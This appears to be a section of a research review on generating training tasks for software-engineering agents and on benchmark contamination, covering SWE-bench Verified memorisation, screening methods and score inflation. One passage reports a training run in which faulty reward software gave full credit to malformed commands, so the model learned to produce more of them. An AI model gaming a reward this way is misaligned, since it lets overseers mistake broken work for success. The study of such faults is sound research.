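*Socratic-SWE* gives the task writer more to go on than a success rate. A language model reads the solver's past trajectories, both successful and failed, and summarizes recurring mistakes and useful strategies as short "skills", each with the conditions in which it applies. The task writer gets a repository and one of these skills, and writes a repair task around it. After the task passes a series of checks, the researchers estimate how useful it would be. They compute g, the change that training on this task would make to the solver, and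 G, the average change from a trusted set of tasks kept apart for this purpose. The task writer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them,

R = cos(g, G),

which is close to 1 when both would push the model in the same direction. This rewards tasks for resembling trusted ones in their effect on the model, whatever their difficulty.

Over three rounds of 12,000 tasks each, Socratic-SWE raised the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B from 42.6% to 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers' adaptation of Self-play SWE-RL, with the same model, harness and number of tasks, reached 47.0%. Without the skills, Socratic-SWE reached 46.2%, so targeting observed weaknesses seems to account for much of the gain. After five rounds, Socratic-SWE had reached 52.0% and the Self-play SWE-RL adaptation 48.0%, and both had almost stopped improving. The researchers attribute this to the fixed pool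 of repositories, which leaves fewer new weaknesses to target each round.

These scores are hard to compare with results from other teams. Liu and colleagues tested the same model in their own harness without further training, and it scored 56.2%, higher than Socratic-SWE's model scored after training. Socratic-SWE's model may have partly learned to cope with a harness that suited it badly. The experiment also includes no model trained on mined tasks.

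### Help with tasks that are too hard

Self-play can produce many bugs that a model never repairs. In a trial reported in *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model made four attempts at each of 63 injected bugs. All four failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on three, so 79.4% of the groups of attempts gave no learning signal. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 unsolved bugs, over a third, at least once in four attempts.

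SWE-growth uses the stronger model as a teacher when the student fails every attempt at a task and the teacher succeeds in at least two of four. The student imitates the teacher's solutions and then tries the task again. If it now has mixed results, succeeding in some attempts and failing in others, the task moves on to reinforcement learning, provided that the teacher still does better. In the trial, three of the five unsolved tasks that went through this process had mixed results afterwards. SWE-growth rewards the injector for bugs that are useful for either kind of training, so the injector learns to avoid bugs that neither model can fix.

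The full method started from 101 real issues and raised a 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, from 27.7% to 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro. Liang and colleagues compared it with three other ways of training the same model:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play alone | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with teacher solutions | 29.9% | 14.7% |
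| Imitation of a teacher on SWE-smith tasks | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

On SWE-bench Pro, SWE-growth beats plain imitation by only 0.9 points, less than the usual variation between evaluation runs. The difference is much clearer on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that none of the models had trained on, where imitation lowered the score and SWE-growth raised it by 6.2 points. Self-play alone gained far less than it had in Meta's experiments, but Liang and colleagues used their own implementation and a different model, so the result is weak evidence about the original method.

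### Rewriting a task until the model solves half its attempts

Kim and colleagues tune task difficulty directly. For FrogNano, their 4-billion-parameter agent, they built TaskPilot, a pipeline that writes new tasks inside real repositories, each with an issue text, a gold patch and hidden tests. Once a task passes the usual before-and-after test run, the model in training attempts it several times. If about half the attempts succeed, the task goes into the training set. If nearly all or none succeed, the pipeline rewrites and retests the task or discards it.

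One task concerns optbinning, a Python library for sorting data into ranges. The library includes a function that looks for the shortest interval containing a given share of the observations, so that it can flag everything outside as an outlier. TaskPilot produced three versions of the issue text, with the same code, gold patch and tests:

| What the issue text contains | Length | Attempts solved |
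|---|---|---|
| The interval must cover enough observations and be as short as possible. | 1,883 characters | 0% |
| The same, plus two rules: observations at either end count, and the width is the upper end minus the lower end. | 2,398 characters | 50% |
| The names of the class and method, an input that fails, and the error it causes. | 403 characters | 100% |

The first version leaves out details that the tests depend on, so the model couldn't know what to build. The third version leads the model almost straight to the fault. The second version describes the behaviour fully without pointing to the code. It is also the longest, so a longer issue text doesn't necessarily make a task easier.

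The example also shows a weakness of the method. The first version looked impossible because it was incomplete, and the rewriting happened to fix that. But a task can also reach a 50% success rate because the model guesses a missing detail correctly half the time, and such unfair tasks caused most of the harm in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Success rates alone can't distinguish them from tasks that are hard but fair. Kim and colleagues also estimate that the tests check only 28% to 38% of the requirements in the issue texts, depending on the round, so some incomplete repairs probably pass.

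Training runs in rounds, each with 200 updates and about 300 tasks tuned to the latest version of the model. Over five rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 39.4% to 49.1%, 53.1%, 56.7%, 59.1% and 61.5%. A first attempt at the fifth round brought weaker gains, so Kim and colleagues switched to a stronger model for writing tasks and accepted only tasks that the agent solved in at most half of its attempts. Bug fixes also fell from 85% of the tasks in the first round to 41% in the last, where feature requests, restructuring and speed improvements made up most of the rest. The final gain of 2.4 points could come from any of these changes.

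### The same score with ordinary tasks

Kim and colleagues also trained the model on about 300 real tasks from SWE-rebench, chosen because the model solved them sometimes but not always. It reached 48.0%. After the first 300 generated tasks, it had reached 49.1%, or 48.2% in a second evaluation. At this size, generated tasks worked about as well as real ones.

The gap is wider for larger sets. Liu and colleagues report that training on real tasks from SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE reached 53.4% at best, against 61.5% for the five rounds of generated tasks. Kim and colleagues used 1,500 tasks for their larger real set, about as many as TaskPilot wrote. But the generated tasks got harder as the model improved, while a set of real tasks chosen for the untrained model would gradually become too easy. The eight-point gap may therefore come from renewing the tasks rather than from generating them.

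Liu and colleagues question whether tuned tasks are needed. They trained the same base model on 3,606 tasks from R2E-Gym, with the original issue texts and tests, and reached a slightly higher score after about a sixth as many attempts.

| | FrogNano | Arctic-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Made by | Kim and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
| Training tasks | About 1,500, generated in five rounds | 3,606 from R2E-Gym |
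| Attempts during training | 256,000 | 43,520 |
| SWE-bench Verified before training | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified after training | 61.5% | 62.0% |
| Gain | 22.1 points | 14.6 points |
| SWE-bench Pro after training | 37.6% | 38.3% |

The count for FrogNano covers only the training updates, so the attempts that TaskPilot used to judge each task's difficulty come on top.

The final scores are nearly equal, but FrogNano gained much more because it started lower. The harness explains much of the difference in starting scores. Switching harness raised the untrained model's score from 8.3% to 37.2% in Kim and colleagues' tests, and Liu and colleagues use yet another harness, which prompts the model to run a relevant test before it submits. FrogNano had to learn to do this, and the share of attempts in which it checked its work rose from 53% before training to 94% afterwards.

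Part of FrogNano's gain also disappears in a different harness. Kim and colleagues tested it in mini-SWE-agent, which resembles the harness Liu and colleagues use, and found that training had raised the score from 43.8% to 56.4%. This 12.6-point gain is slightly smaller than Arctic-SWE's 14.6, although FrogNano had never trained in mini-SWE-agent and Arctic-SWE's model was tested in its own harness.

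Both teams used SWE-bench Verified as their validation set while developing their methods. Liu and colleagues report the score of their best checkpoint, which came at update 340 of 800. Their average between updates 300 and 500 was 58.4%, and by update 500 the score had fallen to the mid-to-high 50s. They also left out 17 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, mostly ones that need internet access. SWE-bench Pro is a better check because neither team used it during development, and the two models' scores on it are less than a point apart. Liu and colleagues later trained on their audited tasks and raised their SWE-bench Verified score to 65.0%, but their score on the original version of SWE-bench Pro stayed at 38.3%.

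Liu and colleagues credit their result to the training recipe, which they tested by trying to make the model memorize 160 tasks that it could already solve at least occasionally. Two public recipes reached about 70% success and then became unstable. One cause was that the software silently repaired malformed commands and still gave full reward, which taught the model to write more of them. Another was that training and new attempts ran at the same time, so some attempts came from outdated versions of the model. After Liu and colleagues fixed these and several other faults, 95.8% of the model's attempts at the 160 tasks succeeded.

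Small changes in training settings can determine whether a run succeeds. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty for long attempts to a similar recipe, the score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 60.0% at update 250 to 20.3% at update 350. Kim and colleagues also penalize length, but only in successful attempts, and saw no such collapse. A poor result on one kind of task may therefore reflect an unsuitable recipe. This could apply to Kim and colleagues' results with real tasks, since they had developed their recipe around generated ones.

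The dispute doesn't settle whether real or synthetic tasks are better, because both sides used a mix. R2E-Gym is partly generated, and TaskPilot's tasks run in repositories and environments that miners had already prepared. The two results show that a good recipe can reach about 62% with a fixed, partly generated set, so frequent renewal isn't necessary to reach that score. Renewal might still help a recipe as strong as Liu and colleagues', but nobody has yet used that recipe to train on TaskPilot's tasks.

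### Tasks written by experts

People can also write training tasks from scratch. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, tested 1,700 tasks from the company's own collections. In 1,000 of them, the agent has to make a specific change to a real repository, and an expert wrote the request, hidden tests and reference solution. In the other 700, the agent has to produce a result in a command-line environment, such as a working configuration or a finished file, which hidden checks inspect.

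The requests are unusually explicit, listing edge cases, output formats and behaviour that must not change. Each requirement has at least one check, which makes the partial-credit reward possible. An expert who writes the request and the tests together can avoid the mismatch between them that the audits found in mined tasks.

Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active at a time. They made one pass through the tasks, about 13,800 attempts in total, and used no imitation learning. The model improved on all six benchmarks they tried.

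| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The smallest gain was on SWE-bench Pro, whose format is closest to the repository tasks. The largest was on SWE-Marathon, where an agent may work for hours on a complete system, although this was a gain of four tasks out of 20. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revised version of Terminal-Bench 3, so their results are not independent. Mehta and colleagues ran each benchmark once, and for two of them they took the "before" score from public leaderboards. On DeepSWE, their own run of the untrained model gave 26.5%, not the 31.0% used in the table, which would make the gain larger than the table shows.

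The improvement also carried over to two harnesses the model had not trained in and to four benchmarks released after Surge had collected its tasks, which makes it less likely that the model only learned the quirks of one benchmark. On DeepSWE, the untrained model's median failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In the failures that Mehta and colleagues examined, the model had overlooked a requirement, tested only the cases its code already handled, broken something else, or relied on an assumption it never checked. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved, which fits a reward that counts each requirement and gives no credit to an attempt that breaks existing behaviour.

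But the study has no control group trained on mined or generated tasks, so it can't show that expert-written tasks are worth their extra cost. The same model might have gained as much from the same number of attempts on 1,700 audited tasks from R2E-Gym or Scale-SWE. Some of the gain may also have come from the partial-credit reward. Mehta and colleagues did not test this by training a second model on the same tasks with an all-or-nothing reward.

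## How can training tasks overlap with benchmarks, and how is overlap screened?

Most comparisons of training tasks rely on SWE-bench Verified, whose 12 Python projects come from the same pool of public code as the training tasks. A model can therefore learn about the benchmark during training without anyone intending it. Researchers screen their training sets for overlap, but each kind of screen has gaps.

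The benchmark's only task from Flask, a web framework, shows what can leak. Flask lets developers group pages into named "blueprints", and a user asked for an error when the name is empty. The fix adds a short check to the file `blueprints.py`:

```python
if not name:
    raise ValueError("'name' may not be empty.")
```

### From the task itself to the teacher's memory

Overlap is most direct when the training set contains the benchmark tasks themselves. A GitHub search for merged pull requests with tests and a linked issue will return the ones used in SWE-bench, and these enter the training set unless someone removes them. The model then trains on the same issue text and tests that are later used to evaluate it.

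Training can also overlap with a benchmark less directly, through another task from the same project. An agent that repairs a different Flask bug learns where the code for each feature is, how to run the tests and what conventions the developers follow. It may also see the benchmark's fix if it works on a later version of Flask, which would normally include the two lines.

Pretraining can also expose a model to the fixed code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched for the benchmark's projects in The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models that runs up to September 2023. The collection includes all 12 projects and 78.9% of the benchmark's fixes. The share is so high because such collections take recent copies of each project, and merged fixes usually stay in the code. This exposure is weaker than practice on the task because the two Flask lines appear as part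 of an ordinary file, with nothing to mark them as the answer to an issue.

Copies of a project can also bring benchmark fixes into training data. Developers fork repositories, upload them again under new names and paste code from one project into another. Wu and colleagues found that 3.2% of the benchmark's fixes were in The Stack v2 although they had disappeared from the project's latest version. They attribute this to outdated copies. In three Java benchmarks, the share was 10% to 12%.

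The least direct way for benchmark content to reach a model is through the teacher in supervised fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues, Jain and colleagues and Yang and colleagues all collected trajectories from commercial Claude models, and Pan and colleagues also used GPT-4o. The training data for these teachers probably included the benchmark's fixes. But the student is trained only on the teacher's output, so a trajectory on a pandas bug is unlikely to reveal much about Flask. The risk is greater when the teacher works on one of the benchmark's own projects, because it may go straight to the right file from memory and the student will imitate that.

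(Answers left in a task's environment are a separate problem, because the agent finds them during the attempt.)

### Which routes generated tasks close

A newly injected bug has never existed before, so it cannot be a benchmark task, which rules out the most direct form of overlap. The exception is reversing an old pull request, which can restore the bug that a benchmark task asks the agent to fix. Yang and colleagues deliberately recreated 92 of 100 SWE-bench tasks from Django this way. Each recreated task would normally get a new identifier and new, model-written issue text, making it hard to recognize.

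Generated tasks can also overlap with a benchmark when they come from the same projects, and they can reveal more of its solutions than mined tasks do. Most bug injectors work on a recent version of the project, which already contains the benchmark's fixes. An agent repairing an unrelated bug in the current `blueprints.py` would see the solution to the benchmark's Flask task in the same file. A mined task from before the fix would not show it. This is one reason to exclude a benchmark's projects entirely, not just its tasks.

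Even a strict exclusion rule can fail. Yang and colleagues report removing all 12 SWE-bench projects from SWE-smith, yet their list of licences for its 128 repositories includes Flask, one of the 12. SWE-bench Verified has only one Flask task, so the slip can hardly have affected their scores.

Issue text can link a generated task to the benchmark even when the projects differ. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang et al., 2026) notes that the model writing SWE-smith's issue texts was shown one from SWE-bench Verified as a style example. The teacher in SERA also followed an example from the benchmark when it described its changes. One example reveals little about any solution, but it steers the training texts towards the benchmark's way of describing bugs, so a model may do better on the benchmark than on requests in another style. SWE-Mirror recreates real issues in different projects, which could carry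 a benchmark issue into training under another project's name. Its users therefore have to screen both the project the issue came from and the one that receives it.

Neither real nor synthetic tasks can remove the effects of any benchmark data that the base model or the teacher model has already been trained on. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own experiments, which train on SWE-smith.

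### Does knowing the project raise the score?

Excluding whole projects is worth the loss of data only if familiarity with a project helps a model solve its tasks. Yang and colleagues tested this with the mathematics library SymPy. For testing, they set aside the SymPy tasks in SWE-bench Verified created after 1 January 2022, of which there were only 22. They then used their rule-based method to introduce 1,276 bugs into a version of SymPy from just before that date, and collected 700 trajectories. The training tasks therefore shared no bugs with the test tasks and did not show their fixes.

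| Model size | Training trajectories | Score on the 22 SymPy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 700 from 100 projects | 13.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | 700 from SymPy | 21.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | The main SWE-smith set | 33.3% |
| 32 billion parameters | The main set, then 700 from SymPy | 42.4% |

Training on SymPy raised both models' scores on SymPy and slightly lowered their scores on the whole benchmark. But each gain amounts to about two of the 22 SymPy tasks. All four SymPy scores are multiples of 1/66, so Yang and colleagues probably averaged three attempts at each task. Even if all 66 attempts per model were independent, the sampling error would be about as large as the gains. The comparison between the smaller models is fairer because both had the same number of trajectories, while the larger model had 700 extra.

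Other evidence is mixed. A model that Shen and colleagues specialized for Django matched its teacher on Django tasks. Xie and colleagues saw no benefit from drawing all their trajectories from the benchmark's projects, but they tested on only 50 tasks.

If the effect is real, it would distort comparisons between training sets. A model trained on a set that includes the benchmark's projects would score higher than one trained on an equally good set without them, but its advantage would disappear on other software. The higher score wouldn't be cheating, since someone who works on SymPy would want an agent that knows SymPy.

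### Matching identifiers and excluding projects

The cheapest screen drops any training task whose identifier also appears in the benchmark. It works only if both datasets name their tasks in the same way. Liu and colleagues ran into this when they screened the training sets for Arctic-SWE, which combine tasks from three sources:

| Dataset | Example of an identifier |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | `pallets__flask-5014` |
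| R2E-Gym | `pillow@5908ccc5` |
| SWE-rebench V2 | `cs-si_eodag-1536` |
| Scale-SWE | `adamchainz_flake8-no-pep420_pr103` |

The benchmark identifies each task by its repository owner, project and pull request number. R2E-Gym uses the project and commit hash, so the same Flask fix would have a different identifier there. Liu and colleagues found no matching identifiers but gave the result little weight, because the three sources' identifiers could not match the benchmark's even for identical tasks.

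They checked for overlap by project instead. Of the benchmark's 12 projects, only Flask appears in their training data. The 7,500 tasks that passed their audit include one from Flask (pull request 3684), and the comparison set, mostly tasks the audit rejected, includes another (pull request 3574). Neither is the benchmark's Flask task, pull request 5014. Both have lower numbers, so developers opened them earlier, and their code probably lacks the benchmark's fix. The sets for the experiment with strengthened tests include no tasks from the 12 projects.

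One overlapping task in 7,500 can't noticeably change a score on 483 benchmark problems, and it can't explain the gap between two training sets that each contain one. So the check rules out project overlap as the cause of Liu and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified. They describe no such check for SWE-bench Pro, their final test. The check also can't show what was in the earlier training data of Qwen3.5, their base model.

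Other teams, including Pan and colleagues, exclude all of the benchmark's projects. Jain and colleagues gave up 44% of the tasks in R2E-Gym this way. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, dropped every SWE-rebench task whose project appears in SWE-bench Verified. After two further filters, for missing containers and long prompts, 5,639 tasks from 1,667 repositories remained. The researchers accepted losing data on "exactly the popular repositories that would help most" so that they could claim more strongly that the benchmark had not leaked.

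Excluding benchmark projects removes more training data as the number of benchmarks grows. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained partly on pull requests in 18 programming languages. Upstage excluded trajectories from every project in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. A team that screens against only one of these benchmarks leaves possible overlap with the other two unchecked.

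Screening by project name also misses related code, such as a fork under another name or a project with benchmark code pasted into it. It would not flag astroid, which is included in SWE-smith, even though Pylint, one of the benchmark's 12 projects, uses astroid to analyse Python code. An agent that has repaired hundreds of astroid bugs may know a good deal about the code behind Pylint's behaviour.

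### Comparing text and code

Researchers can also compare the contents of tasks. The strictest check compares hashes, which are short codes computed from a file or text. Adding a single space changes the hash, so in practice this check finds only exact copies. Kang and colleagues list it alongside checks of identifiers and sources.

Screening for shared sequences of tokens allows looser matches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, details such a screen for 208 benchmarks. The developers indexed every sequence of eight consecutive tokens in the benchmarks' questions and looked for the same sequences in their training documents. Rare sequences counted for more than common ones, and short questions had to match more closely than long ones. The developers removed 0.026% of documents from the dataset with the most matches.

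This low figure counts only the overlap the method can detect, and the developers acknowledge that it misses paraphrased and translated questions. This limitation matters especially for generated tasks, because a model writes new issue text even when the underlying bug is real. If R2E-Gym's pipeline had processed the Flask fix, the issue text would describe the empty blueprint name in different words, and a search for eight matching tokens could easily find no match.

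Screening tasks for similar meaning can catch some paraphrases. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents with 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking first for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and then for similar meaning. The comparison covered only the instructions, not the reference answers. It could therefore miss a training task that has a different story from a benchmark problem but the same solution, or training data that reveals a benchmark's answer without its question.

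Comparing code can also raise false alarms. *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, removed every file that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a solution from one of several benchmarks of short programming problems. This removed 907 of 404,720 files, and 380 of the 907 matched the same solution, a common way of splitting a list in PHP. Most of the removed files probably contained ordinary code that many programmers would write. *CIDR* favors removing too much because the filter removed only 0.22% of the files.

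Small fixes are hard to screen for. One SWE-bench Verified task, from the astronomy library astropy, only requires replacing the number `1` with the variable `right` at the end of a line. The file is almost identical before and after the fix, so a loose comparison would flag both versions, and a 13-token match could come entirely from the surrounding code. To tell whether a model has seen this fix, a screen has to find that line and check which version the training data contained.

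### Cut-off dates and signs of memory

Companies usually keep the training data of commercial models secret, so outsiders can't search it for benchmark tasks. The simplest alternative is to compare dates, because a model can't have read a fix that developers wrote after its training data ends. If the model was fine-tuned on a teacher model's outputs, the teacher's cut-off date matters too.

This screen leaves little of SWE-bench Verified, because most of its fixes date from before 2023 and nearly all the leading models that Wu and colleagues examined have training data from 2024 or later. Companies don't always publish a cut-off date, and where one was missing, Wu and colleagues assumed it was three months before the model's release. A benchmark of newer tasks avoids the problem only until the next generation of models is trained on them.

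BenchChecker, Wu and colleagues' method, instead tests whether a model behaves as if it had read a project, then checks whether the fix was in the project at the time. It needs only the model's written answers and the project's public history.

In the first stage, the method looks for pieces of code or text that recur within the project and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from its context. Suppose many files in the restaurant library import a helper with an odd name. The method gives the model the text up to that name and checks whether any of its many answers continues with it. If a model that has never seen the project guesses correctly with probability P₀, the chance of at least k hits in n trials is

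p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) · P₀^i · (1 − P₀)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. For Python, Wu and colleagues found that a P₀ of about 0.08 worked best. Five hits in 20 trials would then happen by luck about 2% of the time, which suggests that the model has read the project. (The actual method also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.)

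In the second stage, the method takes the last version of the project before the model's cut-off date and looks for the fix in the function where it belongs. It counts rewritten code as a match if the code is similar enough to the original fix. In doubtful cases, it puts the later code into the old version and runs the task's tests.

Wu and colleagues checked the method on open models trained on The Stack v2, where they could look up whether a task's fix was in the training data. For StarCoder2, it flagged 97.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks whose fixes were in the data and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the others. Four existing methods, which need the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, did little better than guessing.

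The method's results also show that dates can be unreliable. Wu and colleagues applied the first stage to RepoBench, a benchmark for completing code in repositories, using 580 repositories created in the last three months of 2023, largely after the reported cut-off dates of the three models they tested. The method still flagged 78 repositories as apparently memorised by CodeLlama-34B, 82 by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and 68 by GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues put the share at about 15%, though these counts work out at 12% to 14%.

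This is probably because new repositories often contain old code. All three models seemed to recognize one such repository, a bundle of Java teaching projects that shares its name and much of its material with a much older GitHub project from 2018. When Wu and colleagues examined the method's false alarms on other repositories created after a cut-off date, 90.3% came from reused code of this kind. Some of the RepoBench cases may still be due to chance, because the 5% threshold they used could flag up to 29 unseen repositories out of 580.

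When Wu and colleagues applied both stages to SWE-bench Verified, every commercial model they analysed showed signs of having been trained on all 12 projects. The result therefore depends only on the second stage, which doesn't query the model. A flagged task is one whose fix was available in code that the model had probably been trained on, but the model may not have memorised it. When they dropped the flagged tasks, the resolve rates of the ten best submissions fell by between 5% and 12% of their original values. But the remaining tasks are those whose fixes developers later removed or rewrote, and these may be harder, which could also explain the drop.

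BenchChecker also misses leaks that involve no code. A model may have been trained on the GitHub issue, the developers' discussion of how to solve it, or a blog post about the bug, and BenchChecker would still classify the task as clean if the fix was missing from the later code. It can also miss a fix if a company trains on complete project histories, because these include changes that developers later removed. For such models, Wu and colleagues suggest excluding every task from a project that the first stage flags. For the commercial models they analysed, that rule would exclude all of SWE-bench Verified.

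## How far has contamination distorted benchmark scores, and how is progress measured now?

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created 18 months earlier, and asked other developers to do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It found that many of the hardest tasks had faulty tests and that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. It concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much models had been exposed to it in training.

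### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the issue text doesn't mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

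One of the faulty tasks asks for Pylint's diagram tool to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue text, so a correct solution that uses any other name crashes before the tests check anything. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three problems with one SymPy function, but the issue text describes only one of them.

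OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362. At least 16.4% of the whole benchmark (82 tasks) is faulty.

To test whether models had memorized benchmark tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, issue text, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details it had not revealed. A judge model rated the answers, and people reviewed the strongest cases. All three models reproduced the fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Given only an identifier, Gemini 3 Flash recited the description of a Django bug and the corrected line of code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from astropy's code word for word. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the test doesn't show how common such memorization is.

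A model can also remember a fix and still apply it incorrectly. GPT-5.2 recalled the two lines that developers had added to Django's login code, and OpenAI describes its answer as the exact gold patch. But the model put the lines too early, before the step that looks for the login name under another label, such as `email`, so those logins would fail.

### Why the two faults make each other worse

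A model that has memorized a fix can pass tests that require details the issue never states. In one Django task, the tests use a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included a statement that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had considered them almost impossible.

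In the restaurant library, a model trained on the maintainer's code would charge the extra cent to the same guest as that code does, so it would pass even a test that accepted only that choice.

As models get better at the fair tasks, more of the points they have left to gain are in the unfair ones, where memory helps most. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible to solve fairly, the highest possible fair score would be 83.6%. Yet *SWE-at-Scale* reports 97% for Qwen3.8-Flash. If that covers all 500 tasks, the model passed at least 65 of the 82. Memory could explain this, but so could better guesses about developers' habits or fixes left in the containers. The engineers may also have judged some tasks too harshly.

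### How many points is memory worth?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how often models recall the benchmark. Experts split each issue text into pieces and showed them to a model over several rounds, from the most general to the most specific. The model also saw the task's identifier, but no code. After each round, the experts checked whether its answer contained correct details not yet revealed. They distinguished between models that named the right file or function, those that knew how the repair worked, and those that reproduced parts of the patch or the tests.

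Every model Chen and colleagues tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 18% is the stronger evidence, because a model that knows Django well can often name the right file from half a sentence, and a good programmer can often infer a repair from the bug's symptom. Chen and colleagues did not run the same test on tasks the models could not have seen, which would have shown how much of the 65% is inference.

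Neither figure measures how many points contamination adds to a score. If a model recalls the patch for 90 of the 500 tasks but could have solved 70 of those anyway, memory adds at most 20 tasks, or four percentage points. If most of the 90 have unfair tests, memory could add nearly 18 points.

Chen and colleagues therefore also measured scores directly, by disguising the projects. A program between the agent and the code replaced the project's names with invented ones, so that Django's `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite` everywhere, and restored the original names in the agent's commands. They also reworded the issue text, changed the order of functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it does. They ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the bug was still there and that everything else still worked.

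| Model | Original projects | Only names changed | All four changes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

Gemini's loss would probably be smaller on the full benchmark, because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, changing the names caused most of the loss, while rewording the issue text lowered scores by between zero and two points. The models seem to depend more on knowing the projects than on recognising the benchmark's wording. Without the familiar names, they used most of their extra actions for searching and reading. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce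 the same patch.

Part of the loss may have nothing to do with memory, since "Ledger" is a worse name than "Query" for code that queries a database. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise doesn't itself make tasks harder, but the evidence is weak because a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

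The disguise also keeps models from using knowledge of the projects that is useful outside the benchmark, so the 6 to 14 points measure familiarity with the projects, including memory of particular fixes. Wu and colleagues found a drop in scores of a similar order of magnitude with BenchChecker.

### Evidence against heavy memorisation

Other researchers looked for memorisation and found little. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, had experts write 284 new tasks for 18 open-source projects. In 70 of them, an agent has to reorganise code without changing what it does. Because these 70 tasks derive from real merged pull requests, a model could have seen the solutions. Raghavendra and colleagues compared each passing patch with the original. If A is the set of lines that the agent added and G the set that the developers added, the similarity is

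J = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G|,

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For 90 tasks in which the agent writes tests, the averages were between 0.08 and 0.11.

Raghavendra and colleagues take the first two figures to mean that the patches share a third to a half of their added lines, which is too low. If two patches are equally long, they share about two thirds of their lines at a J of 0.51 and about half at 0.35. Some overlap is natural when an agent moves existing code, because the moved lines stay the same. The comparison makes it unlikely that models mostly recite whole patches. But the average could hide a minority of copied patches, and a model could still remember the right file and the idea of the fix while writing its own code. The comparison also covers tasks with newly written requests, so it provides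 little evidence about SWE-bench Verified.

Adkins and Trapaidze (2026), in *The Recall Trap*, used SWE-bench Verified to study how to select code for a model that cannot search. They gave models 12 snippets per task and found that several snippets from each of a few files worked better than one from each of many files, by 7.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing more of the right file might help a model recall the fix from its training data. If so, the gain should be larger for popular projects, which appear there more often. But they found almost no link between the gain and a project's GitHub stars (a correlation of about 0.12).

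They call this "a check, not a proof", which is fair. With at most 12 projects, a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a fairly strong link or with none, and all the projects are popular. The check also concerns the difference between two ways of selecting code, and memorization could add many points to a model's score under both without changing that difference.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

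When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The tasks are larger than those in Verified, and people wrote a list of requirements for each one. When OpenAI tested models for memorization, it found fewer and milder cases on Pro than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch from Pro.

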